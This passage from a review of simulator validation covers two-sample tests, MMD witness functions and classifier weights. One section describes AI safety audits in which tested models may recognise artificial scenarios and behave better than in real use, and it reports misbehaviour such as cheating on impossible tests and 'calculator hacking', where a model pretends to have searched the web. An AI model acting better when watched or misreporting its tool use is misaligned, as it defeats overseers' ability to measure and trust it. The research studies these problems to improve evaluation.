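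How much the accuracy of 0.977 matters for testing a support system depends on the test's purpose. A developer who wants to find faults needs customers who are individually plausible, and Qwen's may be good enough. A developer who wants to know how often the system will succeed also needs the right mix of customers. Suppose the system solves 90% of problems when customers answer every question and 50% when they don't. If half of real customers answer every question but 80% of simulated ones do, the system's success rate will be 70% in reality and 82% in the test. A classifier trained on thousands of conversations can detect this kind of error, but people who judge one pair of conversations at a time can't. Veyret and colleagues suggest that their classifiers may have detected a similar problem, in which each conversation is plausible but the set as a whole is unrepresentative. They did not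 establish what the difference was.

The human ratings are also limited for this use because not all the volunteers were experts in technical support. They may have missed customers who described impossible faults or carried out repairs unrealistically. Veyret and colleagues recommend that experts check realism before anyone relies on such a simulator.

The classifier mistook Gemma's single messages for real ones most often, yet Gemma's whole conversations came fourth out of five with the volunteers. Results on single messages call for caution partly because small signs add up over a conversation. If ten customer messages gave independent evidence of equal strength, the accuracy of detection would rise from 0.636 on one message to about 0.86 on all ten for Gemma, and from 0.779 to about 0.99 for Qwen. The actual accuracy on whole conversations was 0.977 for Qwen, which is no higher than this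 rough calculation predicts, and 0.986 for Gemma, which is much higher. This suggests that Gemma's conversations also go wrong in ways that do not appear when it replies to a real chat. A test of a support system involves whole conversations, so the single-message result is a poor guide to choosing a simulator.

The whole conversations are not a perfect guide either, because Gemma also played the agent, and a bad agent could have made them unrealistic. In an actual test, the agent would be the support system. The study came closest to this in a set of conversations where Qwen played the customer and GPT-4o mini played the agent. The classifiers identified all of these as generated, but they may have done so from GPT-4o mini's messages alone.

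GPT-4o mini gave its own simulated customers the highest grade for coherence, although the volunteers found them the least realistic. Veyret and colleagues suspect that it favours its own writing. Coherence is also the wrong measure, since real customers scored only 4.52 and a realistic simulator should score the same. Choosing the simulator closest to 4.52 would not have worked either, because the smallest model scored 4.44 and mmBERT detected its conversations 99.8% of the time. GPT-4o mini's customers tend to write long, polished messages and skip the steps that real people go through to solve a problem. A developer who chose simulated customers by grade might conclude that a support system works well when it has only been tested on easy customers.

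Veyret and colleagues compared only the conversations of real and simulated customers. A more direct check would be to run several support systems with both kinds of customers and see whether the systems rank in the same order.

### Realism win rates for simulated deployments

AI developers also use simulated users to look for misbehaviour in a model before they release it. In Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, one language model acts as an auditor. It plays the user and invents the results of any commands that the model under test tries to run. If the tested model notices signs that the data are artificial, it may recognise the audit and behave better than it would in real use, so resemblance to real data matters in itself for this purpose.

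In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure realism by showing a language model judge one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which is the test. They repeat this with many real transcripts and report the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge thinks the real transcript is the test. If the judge cannot tell the two kinds of transcript apart, the rate should be about 50%. They found that when a judge instead rated each transcript from 0 to 10, the ratings clustered around a few values and the judge sometimes confidently mistook real coding sessions for tests.

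One set of audits gave a model a programming task with a test that was impossible to pass and told it not to edit the tests. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything and 32.8% when it had real system prompts, tool definitions and code to draw on. The tested model's cheating rate did not change significantly. Someone who only wanted to know how often this model cheats on such tasks would have gotten much the same answer from the less realistic audits.

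Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make the auditor's own messages more realistic. The auditor drafts a message, a copy of the tested model criticises it, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks whichever version looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism, and the copy chose among the results. Another copy served as the judge for the win rate, comparing each audit with 20 public ChatGPT conversations and 20 real coding sessions. Over about 149 scenarios, the method raised the win rate for all four tested models:

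| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

An audit can look more natural by drifting away from the behaviour it is meant to test, and the more realistic audits did drift. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for keeping to the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. Realism also improved in the scenarios where the audits stayed on topic, so drift does not explain all of the improvement. But an auditor that maximised the win rate alone could produce a perfectly realistic conversation in which nothing prompts the model to misbehave.

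Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead cut a real coding session partway through and have the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. The auditor steers the session towards a situation such as the model needing to edit a locked file. A judge compared 90 of these audits with 30 other real sessions. Ten of the 30 contained misbehaviour, so that the judge could not identify an audit by misbehaviour alone.

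The audits that continued the original sessions had a win rate of 0.42. Lim and Neo also put the original sessions through the same comparison. These had a win rate of only 0.43 even though they were entirely real, so the appropriate target for the audits was 0.43, not 0.50. Audits that the auditor invented from scratch had a win rate of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the continued and original sessions is −0.040 to 0.015, so the continued sessions would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05.

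However, all 90 audits came from just ten sessions, and the same language model served as both auditor and judge. The judge also read the real opening of each session, which must have made the invented ending harder to spot. The tested model reads the same opening, so this matters less than it might seem, but the win rate does not measure how good the auditor's own contribution is. Realism again conflicted with the purpose of the test in a scenario about misusing a colleague's credentials, where the auditor planted the credentials so discreetly that the tested model sometimes never found them.

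Win rates from different studies are not comparable, because they depend on the judge and on the real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another and found that their judge consistently rated those with harmful requests as less realistic. An audit about a harmful request may therefore score badly however well the auditor imitates a user. A high win rate is also indirect evidence about behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and that nobody can measure this suspicion directly. They consider the win rate closer to an upper limit on what the model notices, since the judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test.

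### Checking the forecast itself

If a simulation is meant to predict how often a model will misbehave, its users can eventually compare the prediction with the rate in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for several of OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

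Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming no change from the previous model. It was more useful when rates changed. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual method, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

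The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had already had with users, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the error remained, so most of it came from differences between the replay software and the real service. They warn that errors from the software and from changes in users' requests can partly cancel, so one accurate forecast does not show that both parts of the simulation are right.

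Simulating the tools is harder still in programming tasks, where one session may involve hundreds of commands. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the commands' results. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services, which raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 in this setting, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. For forecasting those rates, this similarity is stronger evidence of the simulator's validity than the win rate is.

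### When the use changes

The main objection to judging a model only for a stated use is that uses change, and a new use may depend on quantities that the model's builders never checked.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the replay method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of current misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of about three on average. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to using tools and carrying out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to the lack of such tasks in WildChat. Part of the error may have another cause, since calculator hacking is one of the six and the forecast from recent conversations missed it too.

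One reply is that no comparison with existing data avoids the problem, even if every quantity matches perfectly. Law recommends re-examining a model's validity for each new application, and also when its assumptions may have become out of date. If the new system does not exist yet, the analyst can validate a model of the existing system and then modify that model. The more the two systems have in common, the more confidence the result deserves, but Law says that no definitive method exists.

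This answer relies on people doing the extra work, and Law's experience suggests they often don't. After one organisation paid consultants $500,000 for a six-month simulation study, someone there phoned Law to ask for a five-minute explanation of how to validate the model.

The objection is therefore strongest for models that many people will reuse without checking. The builders of these models have good reason to test all the variables together as well, even though this cannot show which errors will matter to a future user. They can also publish the errors that did not matter for the original purpose. The analysts at the pulp plant recorded the 11% error in utilization, so anyone who later wanted to plan maintenance with their model would know what to fix first.

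## The view that the comparison should show where the model fails

The analysts at the pulp plant found the 11% error in utilization because they chose to compare utilization. They could easily have missed an error in a quantity they hadn't thought to check. Supporters of a final view want the comparison itself to reveal such errors and where they occur.

In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani use a two-sample test to search a very large set of functions for the one that most exposes the difference between the model and the data. They then study that function. Analysts usually choose a statistic themselves to suit the model's purpose, which can take considerable expertise. Diefenbacher and colleagues have a similar aim to Lloyd and Ghahramani. Because the generated and real distributions are not identical, they consider the practical goal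 of validation to be measuring how large the remaining discrepancies are and where they lie.

If the comparison shows where the model fails, a developer can decide what to repair, and a user can avoid the outputs that the model gets wrong. Deciding whether the model is good enough still requires a margin or a stated use.

### The witness function

The function that most exposes the difference is the MMD's witness function. Finding it takes no trial and error, because it has a formula.

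A kernel k places a bump, k(x, ·), around every point x, and the functions it allows are built from weighted sums of these bumps. Such functions behave like vectors, with lengths and inner products, and the inner product of a function h with the bump around x is simply h(x). Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, use this property to write the difference between the averages of h over real points X and generated points Y as a single inner product:

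E h(X) − E h(Y) = ⟨h, μ_real − μ_gen⟩

Here μ_real is the average of the bumps around real points, and μ_gen is the average of those around generated points. Among functions of equal length, the inner product is largest for the one that points in the same direction as μ_real − μ_gen. Apart from a scaling factor, the witness function is therefore

f(x) = E k(x, X) − E k(x, Y)

The function f(x) is the average similarity of x to the real data minus its average similarity to the generated data. With a Gaussian kernel, each average is a smoothed histogram, so f is positive where real data are more common and negative where generated data are more common.

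Suppose the real points are 0 and 1, the generated points are 0 and 3, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. At x = 1, the similarities are 0.607 and 1 to the real points, and 0.607 and 0.135 to the generated points.

| x | Average similarity to real points | Average similarity to generated points | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.803 | 0.506 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.371 | 0.43 |
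| 2 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.506 | −0.43 |

The function correctly shows an excess of real data at 1 and of generated data at 3. At 0, f is 0.30 even though both samples have a point there, because the kernel also gives weight to the unmatched real point at 1. A witness function blurs every difference in this way, over a distance set by the bandwidth.

The witness function f averages 0.365 over the real points and −0.067 over the generated ones. The difference, 0.43, is the squared MMD between the samples (if each point's similarity to itself is included), so f shows how much each point adds to the test statistic.

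### Errors found with the witness function

Lloyd and Ghahramani first tried the method on 66 measurements that the astronomer Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. Two of the measurements are far from the rest. A normal curve fitted to all 66 failed the MMD test with a p-value below 0.001, and the witness function showed that the curve put too little probability in the centre and too much on either side. The two outliers had caused these errors by widening the curve, but the largest errors were not at the outliers themselves.

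They then refitted the curve without the outliers, and the p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the new curve makes the two outliers practically impossible. One isolated measurement out of 66 raises a witness function like the one above by only 1/66, or about 0.015. Lloyd and Ghahramani accept this limitation because a test that could detect every type of discrepancy would have little power. But a user who cares about rare extreme values needs a different check.

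Lloyd and Ghahramani next tested neural networks that generate handwritten digits. Samples from these networks look like digits, and their systematic faults are hard to see. Lloyd and Ghahramani generated 3,000 images from a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of generative network, specifying the digit for each image. They compared each digit separately with real examples and looked at the images that the network overproduced most. All ten tests gave p-values below 0.001, and the most overproduced 2s and 3s looked alike.

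The errors could have come from one badly trained network, so the researchers trained 1,500 more from different random starting points and took one image from each. These networks made the same kinds of errors, sometimes drawing a 0 when asked for a 7, or a 5 when asked for an 8. A deeper network, called a deep belief network, no longer confused the digits, except perhaps the 1s, but the strokes in its 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s faded in and out. This fading was absent from the kinds of images that the network produced too rarely.

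They also adapted the method to curves fitted to 13 time series. A standard form of Gaussian process regression, a flexible way of fitting curves, failed the test on nine series, and a system that assembles its own model from simpler parts failed on four. For a series of solar measurements, the witness function showed a narrow region where the data were denser than the standard method predicted. The measurements varied less in that period than in others, but the variation in the model was constant.

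### Classifier weights

A witness function shows a difference between densities, but the likelihood ratio that a classifier estimates can also serve as a map. With equal sample sizes, and C(x) as the classifier's probability that x is real, the weight

w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x))

estimates the real density at x divided by the generated density. A score of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, which means that the model produces such points at the right rate. A score of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, so real data are four times as common there, and a score of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.25.

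The ratio is more useful than the difference for rare events. Suppose a region contains 4 of every 10,000 real events and 1 of every 10,000 generated ones. The difference in probability is 0.0003, which would hardly be visible in a witness function, but the weight is 4. However, the classifier has few examples from which to learn that weight.

Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend plotting a histogram of the weights of the generated points. A good model's histogram has a narrow peak around 1 and tails that fall off quickly. A long tail of large weights means the model produces too few points in some regions. Tails in both directions mean the model produces too few points in some regions and too many in others, which suggests more widespread errors. To find these regions, the analyst looks at where the points with very high or very low weights lie in the data.

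They also recommend computing the weights of real points, which should have a similar histogram. This can reveal parts of the distribution that the model omits. Suppose a model never generates one kind of event that makes up 10% of the real data, and is otherwise perfect. Every generated point then has a weight of 0.9, so the histogram for generated points is a narrow peak close to 1. The missing events appear only among the real points, where their weights are extremely large. An average weight below 1 over the generated points is another warning, since it should be exactly 1 if the classifier is right and the model omits nothing.

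The AUC summarises the classifier's overall performance. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random real point a higher score than a random generated one. An AUC near 1 means the samples are easy to tell apart, but one near 0.5 is as ambiguous as a low accuracy.

### Closure tests

The weights are useful only if the classifier has learned the right ratio. Diefenbacher and colleagues check this with a closure test, in which they weight each generated point by w(x) and compare the resulting histograms of single variables with those of the real data.

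For example, suppose 30% of real customers and 20% of simulated ones wait more than ten minutes. The correct weights are 1.5 for long waits and 0.875 for the others, and the reweighted share of long waits is 0.2 × 1.5, or 30%. If the classifier gave weights of 1.25 and 0.9375 instead, the reweighted share would be only 25%, which would show that the classifier had found half of the error.

If the histograms visibly disagree after reweighting, the classifier is unreliable, but a match doesn't prove that it is right. In the earlier example of events with three properties, half of the generated events are impossible. The correct weights are 2 for possible events and 0 for impossible ones, while a classifier that had learned nothing would give every event a weight of 1. Both sets of weights pass the closure test because the histograms already match before reweighting.

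### Scores for single observations

Other statistics can also be broken down into contributions from individual points. Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, gives a general definition for any statistic T that does not depend on the order of the points:

L(x) = E[T, given that one point is x] − E[T]

L(x) is the average change in the statistic T when x replaces an ordinary member of the sample. If T is the MMD between a sample and a known reference distribution, L(x) is proportional to the witness function.

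Dorigo tested this on the LHC Olympics data, a benchmark for finding unusual events in particle physics. The scores came from five million random batches of 1,000 events and had a correlation of 0.9993 with the directly computed witness function. The definition is most useful for statistics that have no witness formula. This experiment does not show how well it works for them, because it used a shortcut that applies only to statistics averaged over pairs or other small groups of points.

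Dorigo also distinguishes unusual points from points that contribute to a discrepancy. A single two-hour wait at a bank is unusual but adds little to the difference between real and simulated queues. Six-minute waits are ordinary, but each one adds to the difference if the real data contain too many of them compared with the simulated data.

Some discrepancies have no location. In another of Dorigo's experiments, single events of two kinds had exactly the same distribution, so no classifier could tell them apart one at a time. The two kinds differed only because events of one kind shared a hidden value, which made them depend on one another. A queueing model could similarly produce the right mix of waiting times but fail to make waits at one o'clock longer after a busy noon, and a map of individual waiting times would not show the fault.

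*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, published in October 2026, scores data points using two denoisers, one trained on each sample. A denoiser is a model that reconstructs a data point after noise has been added to it. A point's score is the difference between the two denoisers' reconstruction errors, and the test statistic is the difference between the samples' average scores.

To check whether the scores locate differences, the researchers drew 500 points from a mixture of three clusters and 500 from a copy in which they had replaced about 10% of the points. They ranked the second sample by score and measured what share of the top 10% were replacements. A random ranking would give about 10%. The table shows averages over ten runs in which the denoisers came from simple models fitted to separate data.

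| Planted points | Planted share of the top-ranked points | Runs in which the test rejected |
|---|---|---|
| New cluster between the others | 89% | 9 of 10 |
| Shifted copy of a cluster | 79% | 9 of 10 |
| Stretched copy of a cluster | 38% | 4 of 10 |

The stretched copy had the same centre as an original cluster, so many of its points fell where unaltered points were also common, and no score could have reliably told them apart. Even denoisers computed from the true distributions raised the share to only 44%.

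### Maps of images and directions

For images, it is also useful to know which part of the picture differs. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early attempt by Jitkrittum and colleagues (2016) to make a test itself interpretable. They proposed comparing two distributions at locations chosen to maximise a lower bound on the test's power. These locations indicate where the distributions differ.

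Javanbakhat and colleagues start from an existing test that passes two groups of images through a neural network and compares their average features. They score each image's influence by how much the test statistic falls when they remove that image. They also trace the statistic back through the network to see which regions of an image affect it most, and display the result as a heat map.

They compared groups of real images, but the method would work the same way for real and generated ones. In one experiment, the first group had 200 squares and the second had 40 squares and 160 ellipses. The p-value rose as they removed the images with the highest scores. This is weak evidence, because a high score already means that removing the image lowers the statistic. The median scores in the second group are more informative, because they were positive for the ellipses and negative for the squares.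 In photographs of retinas, the scores also tended to rise with the severity of eye disease.

Javanbakhat and colleagues formed two groups of brain scans by hippocampal volume, so they knew where the difference should be. The heat maps highlighted the hippocampus and the area around it. This shows that the maps can recover a known difference in a real medical image, but it doesn't show how often they would highlight a region where the groups are the same.

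Ma, Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport*, show both where two samples differ and in which direction. They spread reference points evenly over a disc (or a ball, in higher dimensions) and compute two smooth maps, one carrying the points to the first sample and the other to the second. An arrow at each reference point shows the difference between its two destinations. The test statistic is based on the average squared length of the arrows, so it can be divided into a contribution from each variable.

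With 2,000 points per sample, shifting the mean of the first variable gave arrows that were almost all horizontal and shares of 0.990 and 0.010. Increasing the spread of both variables gave arrows that pointed outwards and shares of 0.486 and 0.514. When only the correlation changed, the shares were again nearly equal, so they could not alone distinguish this case from the previous one, but the arrows formed a shearing pattern.

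Ma and colleagues also compared where members and casual customers of a bike-hire scheme in Jersey City began their rides. The shares were 0.430 for longitude and 0.570 for latitude, so the groups differed in both directions. The arrows are harder to use here because they appear on the reference disc, not on a map of the city. Ma and colleagues drew a separate map of the difference in density to show which neighbourhoods differed.

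The method that produces the arrows is not always more powerful than the MMD. With 200 points per sample, it detected a correlation of 0.4 between two variables 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the MMD. It detected a 20% increase in the spread of five variables 41% of the time, compared with 80% for the MMD.

### False findings after a rejection

Running a global test at the 5% level does not limit how many regions an analyst wrongly marks as different. Suppose an analyst divides the data into 100 regions, only one of which contains a real difference, and tests each region at the 5% level. On average, about five of the other 99 will also look significant, even if the global test has already correctly detected a difference.

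The analyst can test each region at the 0.05% level instead, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% but greatly reduces power. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Lloyd and Ghahramani used for their 13 time series, is less strict. With m tests, the analyst finds the largest i for which the ith smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m, and rejects the i hypotheses with the smallest p-values. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the rejections at or below 5%.

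Ćmiel and Ledwina (2025), in *Diagnostic tools for exploring differences in distributional properties between two samples*, control errors within parts of a one-dimensional distribution. They pool the two samples, divide the pooled values into tenths, and draw bars showing the gap between the samples' cumulative curves at many points. For each tenth, they calculate limits that all its bars would stay inside 95% of the time if the distributions were equal. These limits account for checking many bars within a tenth, but not for checking all ten tenths. If the tenths were independent, at least one would show a false difference 40% of the time. Because the tenths are not independent, the true rate is probably lower, but it is still well above 5%.

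In one of their examples, they compared the response times of 101 nerve cells of one type with those of 48 cells of another, all recorded in the visual cortex of cats. Bars in the lowest two tenths and the highest tenth crossed their limits, which suggests that the tails of the distributions differ. But their global test, which uses the largest bar to account for searching across all of them, found no significant difference at the 5% level. The difference in the tails is therefore not established, though it is a reason to collect more data.

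The newer methods give even less protection. The path-based scores rank observations but provide no error rate for any single observation. According to the paper, flagging individual points with a guarantee would require an additional procedure. Javanbakhat and colleagues give no error rates for their heat maps.

### The cost of splitting the data

An analyst can also search for a difference in one half of the data and test it in the other. The second half then has to answer only one question, so no correction for the search is necessary. Kübler and colleagues learn a witness function from the first half and test whether its average differs between the real and generated points in the second. At the 5% level, the power is approximately

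Φ(r√N − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, N is the total number of points in the second half, and r is the difference between the witness function's two averages divided by a measure of its noise.

Suppose there are 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points, and the witness function averages 0.12 standard deviations higher on the real points, so r is 0.06. If the analyst knew this function in advance and tested it on all 2,000 points, the power would be 85%. Testing it on only half of them would reduce the power to 60%. The actual loss may be larger, because a witness function learned from only 1,000 points is less accurate.

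A better statistic can make up for this loss. In one experiment, the path-based tests compared scans of left lungs with a sample in which 10% of the scans showed right lungs. With 200 scans per sample for training and 200 for testing, the best version had a power of 97%. The strongest competing method had 64%, and an MMD test that used all 400 scans per sample without splitting them had 44%. The advantage was less consistent for pictures of shoes, where two of the four path-based versions had less power than the unsplit MMD test at every sample size.

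### How the kernel or classifier limits the map

In the example with real points 0 and 1 and generated points 0 and 3, the bandwidth was 1. With a bandwidth of 0.25, the witness function is practically zero at 0, where the samples match, and 0.5 at 1. With a bandwidth of 10, it is highest near −8, where neither sample has any points. All three functions are correct for their kernels, but only those with bandwidths of 0.25 and 1 help locate the error.

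*Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* chooses the representation of the data that maximises the test's estimated power. However, a more powerful test does not necessarily show more clearly where the model fails. Kübler and colleagues show that the most powerful witness function also accounts for noise, so it gives less weight to differences in directions where the data vary a lot. It can therefore look different from the difference between the densities.

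Smoothed histograms become too noisy to interpret in high dimensions, so Lloyd and Ghahramani reduced the digit images from 784 pixels to the two combinations of pixels that varied most, and compared the images only on those. In an artificial example with ten variables, the same approach clearly identified the one cluster that the model had fitted badly. But an error that leaves both combinations unchanged would not appear on the map.

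Learned maps can miss errors in similar ways. If a classifier cannot represent a difference, its weights stay near 1 where the model is wrong. The path-based test has no power if both of its denoisers learn the same wrong approximation.

An analyst can look for such blind spots by introducing a known error, as in the path-based experiments. For example, the analyst can split the held-out data in two, remove a tenth of the points from one region of the second half, and map the difference between the halves. If the map does not show this change, it probably would not show a generative model's error of that size in the same place.

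## What a test that finds no difference shows

When a test does not reject a model, either the model is accurate or the test had little chance of detecting its errors. The permutation test with three values in each sample could not have rejected any model at the 5% level, so its p-value of 0.10 was no evidence that the model was right.

A pass is stronger evidence against a particular error when the test has more power to detect that error. A perfect model passes a test at the 5% level 95% of the time. If the power is 90%, a model with the error passes only 10% of the time, so a pass is 9.5 times as likely from the perfect model. If the power is 10%, the faulty model passes 90% of the time, so a pass is almost as likely from the faulty model as from the perfect one. An equivalence test accounts for this by requiring the data to rule out large differences, but after an ordinary test the analyst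 has to work out the power separately.

### Rare cases

Suppose one bank customer in 1,000 comes in to settle a dead relative's affairs and occupies a cashier for an hour, and a simulator never generates such customers but is otherwise perfect. A sample of 500 real customers contains none of them with probability 0.999^500, or 61%. When that happens, the real sample looks exactly like a sample from the simulator, so no test can reject more often than its false-alarm rate. Any test at the 5% level therefore has power of at most 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.05, or 42%.

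| Real customers | Chance that none is of the rare kind | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 14% |
| 500 | 61% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 65% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 95% |

Generating more simulated customers does not raise these limits, and most tests fall well short of them. Even an analyst who knows to count hour-long visits, and finds none in the simulated sample, needs at least five in an equally large real sample to get a one-sided p-value below 5% (1/32, or about 0.03). An 80% chance of seeing at least five takes about 6,700 real customers. Extra simulation does help this analyst, because if a million simulated customers include no hour-long visits, one such visit among 3,000 real customers gives a p-value of about 0.003.

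A general-purpose test does much worse. With a Gaussian kernel, leaving out one case in 1,000 produces a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of at most 0.0014. Two samples of 3,000 from the same normal distribution typically have an MMD of about 0.017 if the bandwidth is one standard deviation, so sampling noise would hide the missing customers.

### Power and the number of variables

Kernel tests can lose power as the number of variables grows. The error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the number of variables, which is partly why some researchers believed that these tests work well however many variables the data have. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) points out that if the true MMD shrinks as variables are added, it becomes harder to tell from zero even when the error stays the same.

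Whether power falls as the number of variables grows also depends on how the difference between the distributions changes. If all variables are normal with a variance of 1, for example, an experimenter could shift the mean of only the first variable or of every variable. Earlier experiments had used both designs. Power fell quickly when only the first mean was shifted, but slowly when every mean was shifted, because each added variable then provided more evidence.

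Reddi and colleagues call a comparison "fair" if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence stays constant as the number of variables grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two distributions, over points drawn from one of them, and it limits how well any test can distinguish them. In the normal example, it is half the sum of the squared shifts. Shifting one variable by one standard deviation gives 0.5 however many variables there are, so this design is fair. Shifting all of them gives 0.5 per variable, so the divergence grows with the number of variables.

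In fair simulations with shifted means and with one variable too spread out, the power of the MMD test fell as variables were added, at every bandwidth that Reddi and colleagues tried. Their formulas suggest that this happens because the squared MMD itself shrinks. With the bandwidth set by the usual rule, the median distance between points, a shift of one standard deviation in one variable gives a squared MMD of about 0.033 with 10 variables, 0.0036 with 100 and 0.00037 with 1,000, so it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of variables. With a bandwidth that grows more slowly, it falls exponentially. The simulations and formulas cover only particular distributions and do not prove a general theorem about power, and Reddi and colleagues say that they have not completely settled the question.

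A year later, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived the power for shifts in the mean. For n cases per sample and d uncorrelated variables with a variance of 1, at the 5% level, it is approximately

Φ( (nΨ²/√8 − 1.645√d) / √(d + nΨ²) )

where Ψ² is the sum of the squared shifts. The formula applies to the energy distance and to the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, although the proof requires bandwidths larger than the usual one.

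Suppose each sample has 200 cases and one variable's mean is off by half a standard deviation. An ordinary test on that variable alone would detect the error more than 99% of the time. The MMD test has a power of 54% with 100 variables, 14% with 1,000 and 7% with 10,000. To keep the power constant, the sample size has to grow roughly as the square root of the number of variables.

Ramdas and colleagues also prove that no test can do better in this setting if it has to detect a shift in any direction. The loss of power therefore comes from not knowing where the error is. An analyst who expects errors in only a few variables can avoid much of this loss by testing each of the 1,000 variables separately, at a level of 0.005% to allow for the number of tests. This detects the shift 83% of the time. If the same total shift were spread evenly over all 1,000 variables, the separate tests would have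 almost no power, but the MMD test would still have 14%.

### Errors in dependence

Given enough data, the energy distance detects a model that pairs heights with weights at random when those are the only two variables, but it may miss such errors when there are many variables. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves that, with many variables, the energy distance and the MMD with a Gaussian kernel mainly detect differences in the means and variances of single variables.

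This happens because both tests use only the distances between points. A squared distance is a sum over all the variables. When there are many weakly related variables, this sum stays close to its average, which depends only on the variables' means and variances. With 1,000 independent variables of variance 1, the distance between two points averages about 44.7, with a standard deviation of only 1. A model with the right means and variances but the wrong dependence between variables therefore produces almost the same distances as the real data.

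The theorem concerns tests calibrated by shuffling. Let p be the number of variables and n and m the two sample sizes. Zhu and Shao let p grow without limit while n and m either stay fixed or grow more slowly than p. The bandwidth grows as √p, as it does under the usual rule. The variables must be only weakly dependent. For example, each may depend on neighbours up to κ places away in a sequence, as long as κ is small compared with √p when the sample sizes are fixed, and nmκ is small compared with p when they grow.

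Whether the sample sizes grow or stay fixed, power approaches 100% if the average squared difference in means, or the average difference in variances, does not shrink to zero. Variances that are too large in some variables and too small in others can cancel in this average. If the sum of the squared differences in means and the total difference in variances are both small compared with √(p/nm), tests on growing samples have power no higher than the significance level. Under the same conditions, tests on samples of fixed size lose much of their power, and they lose all of it if the squared differences in covariance, summed over all pairs of variables, are also small compared with p.

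In one simulation, Zhu and Shao compared independent coin tosses with tosses that came in identical pairs. In another, the dependent tosses came in threes, and the third was heads exactly when the first two matched. The error then appears only when all three tosses are considered together, as in the earlier example of events with three properties. With 70 cases in one sample and 30 in the other, the results agreed with the theory, which predicts a large loss of power for the pairs and no useful power for the groups of three.

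The errors a test can detect depend on the distance it uses. Zhu and Shao also tested a version of the energy distance that adds up the absolute differences between two points, variable by variable. This version cannot detect errors in the dependence between variables, even with unlimited data. In high dimensions, however, it can distinguish normal variables from variables that are always +1 or −1. The ordinary version misses this difference because the means and variances match. Zhu and Shao recommend using the variable-by-variable version to check each variable separately before looking for errors in dependence.

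### How the blind spot shrinks with more data

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) refined this result by working out which differences the MMD detects when the total sample size N grows at different rates. The last two columns of the table give the value of each rate for 100 and 1,000 variables. The theory concerns rates of growth, so these numbers indicate scale rather than exact thresholds.

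| N grows more slowly than | Differences that the MMD mainly detects | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | Means and total variance | 10 | 32 |
| p^1.5 | Means, variances and covariances | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| p^3.5 | Moments up to the fourth | 10 million | 32 billion |

The theory assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of independent components and that no single direction accounts for a large share of the total variance. The second assumption excludes data in which every pair of variables has the same positive correlation. The results on higher moments also require the distributions to be fairly similar.

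In one of Yan and Zhang's simulations, the first sample had 50 independent normal variables and the second had 50 Poisson variables with the same mean and variance. When the samples were small compared with 50^1.5, or about 350 cases, the MMD test reported a difference about as often as it would have if there were none. A Poisson variable takes only whole numbers, so anyone who looked at a few values of one variable would have seen the difference.

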